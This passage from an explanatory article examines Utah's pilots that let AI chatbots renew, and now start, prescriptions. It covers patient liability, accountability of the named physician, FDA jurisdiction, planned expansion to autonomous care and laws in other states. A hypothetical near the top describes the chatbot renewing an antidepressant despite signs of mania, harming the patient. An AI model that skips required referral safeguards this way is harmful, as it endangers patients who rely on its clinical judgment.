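The board has since gained a larger role. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the board set up an AI working group this year that meets regularly with the office, comments on new proposals and helps find specialists to review them. Applicants must then revise their plans in response to the combined comments of the working group, the Division and other clinical reviewers. The office and the agency that co-signs still make the final decision.

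Legion probably did not go through this process. It signed in March, and in late April the state was still inviting the board to start reviewing future proposals. The working group could still examine Legion's plan before the launch, or before the chatbot begins sending renewals to pharmacies without prior review.

### What a harmed patient could do

Suppose a man who takes venlafaxine tells the chatbot that he has barely slept for a week and has started three businesses. These are signs of mania, but the system renews his prescription anyway. A month later he is in hospital and has spent his savings.

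He could sue. In its summary of Legion's agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the state gives up certain licensing enforcement but "does not waive any liability or legal remedies" if a patient is harmed. The office's FAQ lists three further protections:

- Every prescription goes out under the licence of a human physician, who is the prescriber of record.
- A company may not use its terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.
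- Before it enrols a patient, a company must either buy malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself.

Nolla Health's contract for its acne pilot is an example of such promises in legal language. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to limit its liability for "physical, medical, or legal harm" from the AI's output and requires the company to show the state its user terms before launch. It also preserves the remedies of anyone who is "physically harmed". If Legion's contract uses the same words, lawyers might argue over whether they cover a manic episode and lost savings. The state's broader assurance that patients keep all their remedies would help the man in that argument.

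He would also need evidence, and Public Citizen warned that patients may struggle to get the records that show what happened and who was responsible. It wanted a record of each AI-assisted encounter showing what information the system used, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. Software could keep such records better than many clinics because it can save every question and answer, while a doctor who approves a renewal from an inbox may leave only a signature. This would help the man only if Legion kept the full record and he could obtain it.

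The FAQ gives no minimum amount of insurance cover for paying a patient who wins a malpractice claim. A company that insures itself pays claims from its own funds. Legion is a young company that has raised a little over $23 million in total, according to Constantin. It plans to spend its new money on expanding to more states. Because a malpractice claim can take years, a patient would be safer if an outside insurer covered the company.

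A lawsuit would compensate the man but might do little for future patients. Licensing authorities normally protect them by disciplining careless practitioners, but Utah has given up part of that power for AI renewals. In return, the state can end Legion's pilot at any time, though it is less certain how quickly officials would learn of a problem. The office requires Nolla and Expect Fitness, which has a physical therapy pilot, to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and their systems then return to full human review. The summary of Legion's agreement mentions only monthly reports.

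### The doctor whose name is on the order

As long as a clinician checks each request in advance, someone can explain why a patient got a drug. Once those checks end, the doctor named on the order may never have heard of the patient. The office says this doctor is still accountable because physicians set the protocol the AI follows.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, says the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems, but it is unclear whether the company behind an AI system would bear the same responsibility. Courts "have not worked that out", she said in comments quoted by Stanford Law School, mainly because no one has yet brought them such a case. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, but having insurance does not determine who is at fault.

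In the venlafaxine case, the physician might say that the protocol required a referral for signs of mania and the software failed to follow it. Legion might answer that a licensed physician was responsible for the order. A court could hold either or both liable. The patient might eventually receive compensation, but unsettled law usually makes a case slower and more expensive.

Doctors can reasonably take responsibility for rules as well as for individual decisions. Under a standing order, for example, a nurse may give flu vaccines to patients the doctor has never met. But the nurse can notice that a patient looks ill, and can lose their licence. A chatbot has no licence, so more of the responsibility falls on the doctor who approved its rules.

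To carry that responsibility, the physician would need to know how often the system makes mistakes and have the power to change its questions or stop it. The FAQ does not say whether the named physician can halt renewals. It also does not limit how many renewals can go out under one physician's name.

If the chatbot renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month, a doctor who spent two minutes on each would need about 67 hours to review them all. Reviewing the 5% to 10% sample set out in Doctronic's agreement would take between three and seven hours. A physician who did that work and could stop the system would be accountable much as the head of a clinic is. A physician who only lent their name would give patients someone to sue but would do nothing to prevent harm.

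### The federal position

States license doctors in the United States, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical technology. Software that renews prescriptions could fall under both. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which the states oversee. Some experts told the Associated Press that the FDA should also regulate the system because it directly affects medical care. The executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

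Utah cannot settle this question because it can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) carried a summary that wrongly implied the state had waived federal rules too, saying that state and federal laws bar AI from handling prescriptions and that Utah had "waived those requirements".

The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene for now. A spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was "committed to encouraging medical innovation", according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The FDA's inaction therefore does not mean it has found these systems safe. Public Citizen's *Worst Pills, Best Pills* (2026) quotes a prediction in a journal article on Doctronic that "nothing will happen" unless the agency acts. The FDA's powers protect patients only if the agency uses them, though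 state officials can fairly say that it still has them.

On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper that ranks medical devices using generative AI by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that prescribing medication is one of the paper's examples of a fully autonomous function. Legion's later stages would probably rank as close to fully autonomous, though a renewal carries less risk than a new prescription.

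The FDA discussion paper does not settle whether Legion needs federal permission. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it leaves open which AI functions count as medical devices, and formal policy could be months or years away. The agency's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and, years later, the main guidance. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the agency is not proposing a change of policy or addressing whether it would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers have raised concerns about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

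The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product reaches patients if the company monitored it closely afterwards. Utah's pilots take much the same approach. A yes would help supporters of the pilots but also make the quality of the monitoring more important. The comment period closed on 19 October.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if both the state involved and the FDA authorised the system first. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced it on 7 January 2025, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. It had no cosponsors as of April 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238* (2026), and was still in committee in May. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends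 in early January 2027.

The bill would give AI a legal status that Utah has not, since Legion's orders will carry a physician's name. But it would also require a federal decision that the particular system is fit to prescribe, which Utah does not require. A critic of Legion's pilot could reasonably prefer the bill's two approvals to the present arrangement.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

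Legion's founders openly plan to go beyond renewals. On Y Combinator's site they describe three phases. The first was a clinic in which psychiatrists and AI work together, and the second is the Utah pilot, which they call "semi-autonomous care". The third is "fully autonomous care", in which AI would handle more kinds of treatment without a clinician leading the work. They say this would happen one task at a time, with strict limits, continuous auditing and referral to clinicians when needed. They also tell investors that their approach shifts the industry's economics "from humans to tokens", the units of text AI companies use to measure and price their models' work.

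Critics who warn that a narrow approval will widen can point to the company's plan. They can also point to the three pilots that Utah added in October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Company | Agreement | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | October 2025 | Renew nearly 200 common drugs |
| Legion Health | March 2026 | Renew a short list of psychiatric drugs |
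| August AI | Announced October 2026 | Renew existing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Announced October 2026 | Diagnose mild acne and start treatment with creams or gels |
| Expect Fitness | Announced October 2026 | Assess symptoms and provide physical therapy exercises |

Nolla's pilot is the biggest change. Supporters had defended AI renewals partly because a human had already chosen the drug. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Nolla's AI will choose the drug itself, in a service that starts at $4.99 a month. Utah approved new prescriptions by AI nine months after announcing its first AI renewals. Axios reported in April that the state had also relaxed rules for some dental diagnoses and for a youth therapy programme in schools.

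The state answers that approving one use does not approve the next. Each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks, and the office can end it at any time. Nolla's system may treat only adults, may not prescribe pills, and must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. With Nolla, Utah is allowing a more difficult kind of decision, but in a field where errors tend to do less harm.

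These limits can change. Nolla's contract lets the parties amend its safety plan and scope of work in writing, without a new agreement. The office also says "nothing is excluded forever" about the uses it now rules out, although it will demand more evidence for riskier uses.

The 12-month limit may also give companies more time than it seems to. Doctronic's 12 months began when it signed its contract, but Nolla's begin only when its service opens to customers. Legion signed between the two. If Legion's contract follows Nolla's wording, its 12 months will start only at launch. Under Doctronic's wording, Legion would have about eleven weeks left if it launched at the end of December.

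The power to cancel an agreement protects patients from a product that is doing badly. It protects them less from gradual expansion, because each new pilot can look like a small step from the last. Waiting for results from one step before taking the next would protect them better, but Utah has not consistently done so. It approved Legion before publishing Doctronic's five-month results, and it approved new prescriptions before Legion had renewed anything. By October it had some evidence from Doctronic, but the results it published in May came from a period when doctors still reviewed every request.

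### Other states

Texas and Wyoming have also waived rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, the Associated Press reported in July. Doctronic was in talks in June about expanding to Arizona and Wyoming. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) says Arizona, Delaware and Texas could see disputes like Utah's, because they too have programmes for relaxing rules and have not settled who oversees clinical AI.

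Some supporters want permanent rules instead of temporary waivers. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state lawmakers to copy, has published a model law called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It would create an Advisory Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice inside a state's licensing division. That would give AI its own specialist body, but like Utah's doctors in April, the board could have expertise but no vote.

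Several states have restricted what AI may do or claim in healthcare. A California law prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as a licensed health professional, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Nevada bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Neither law is about renewing prescriptions, though California's would matter to Legion if it offered its chatbot there as a psychiatrist.

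Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counted more than 280 state bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, of which 33 had become law in 22 states. Seven states had set rules for consumer chatbots, and many of those rules were meant to protect users' mental health. A company that wants to offer the same psychiatric service nationwide will therefore have to follow different rules in different states unless Congress or the FDA sets a common standard.
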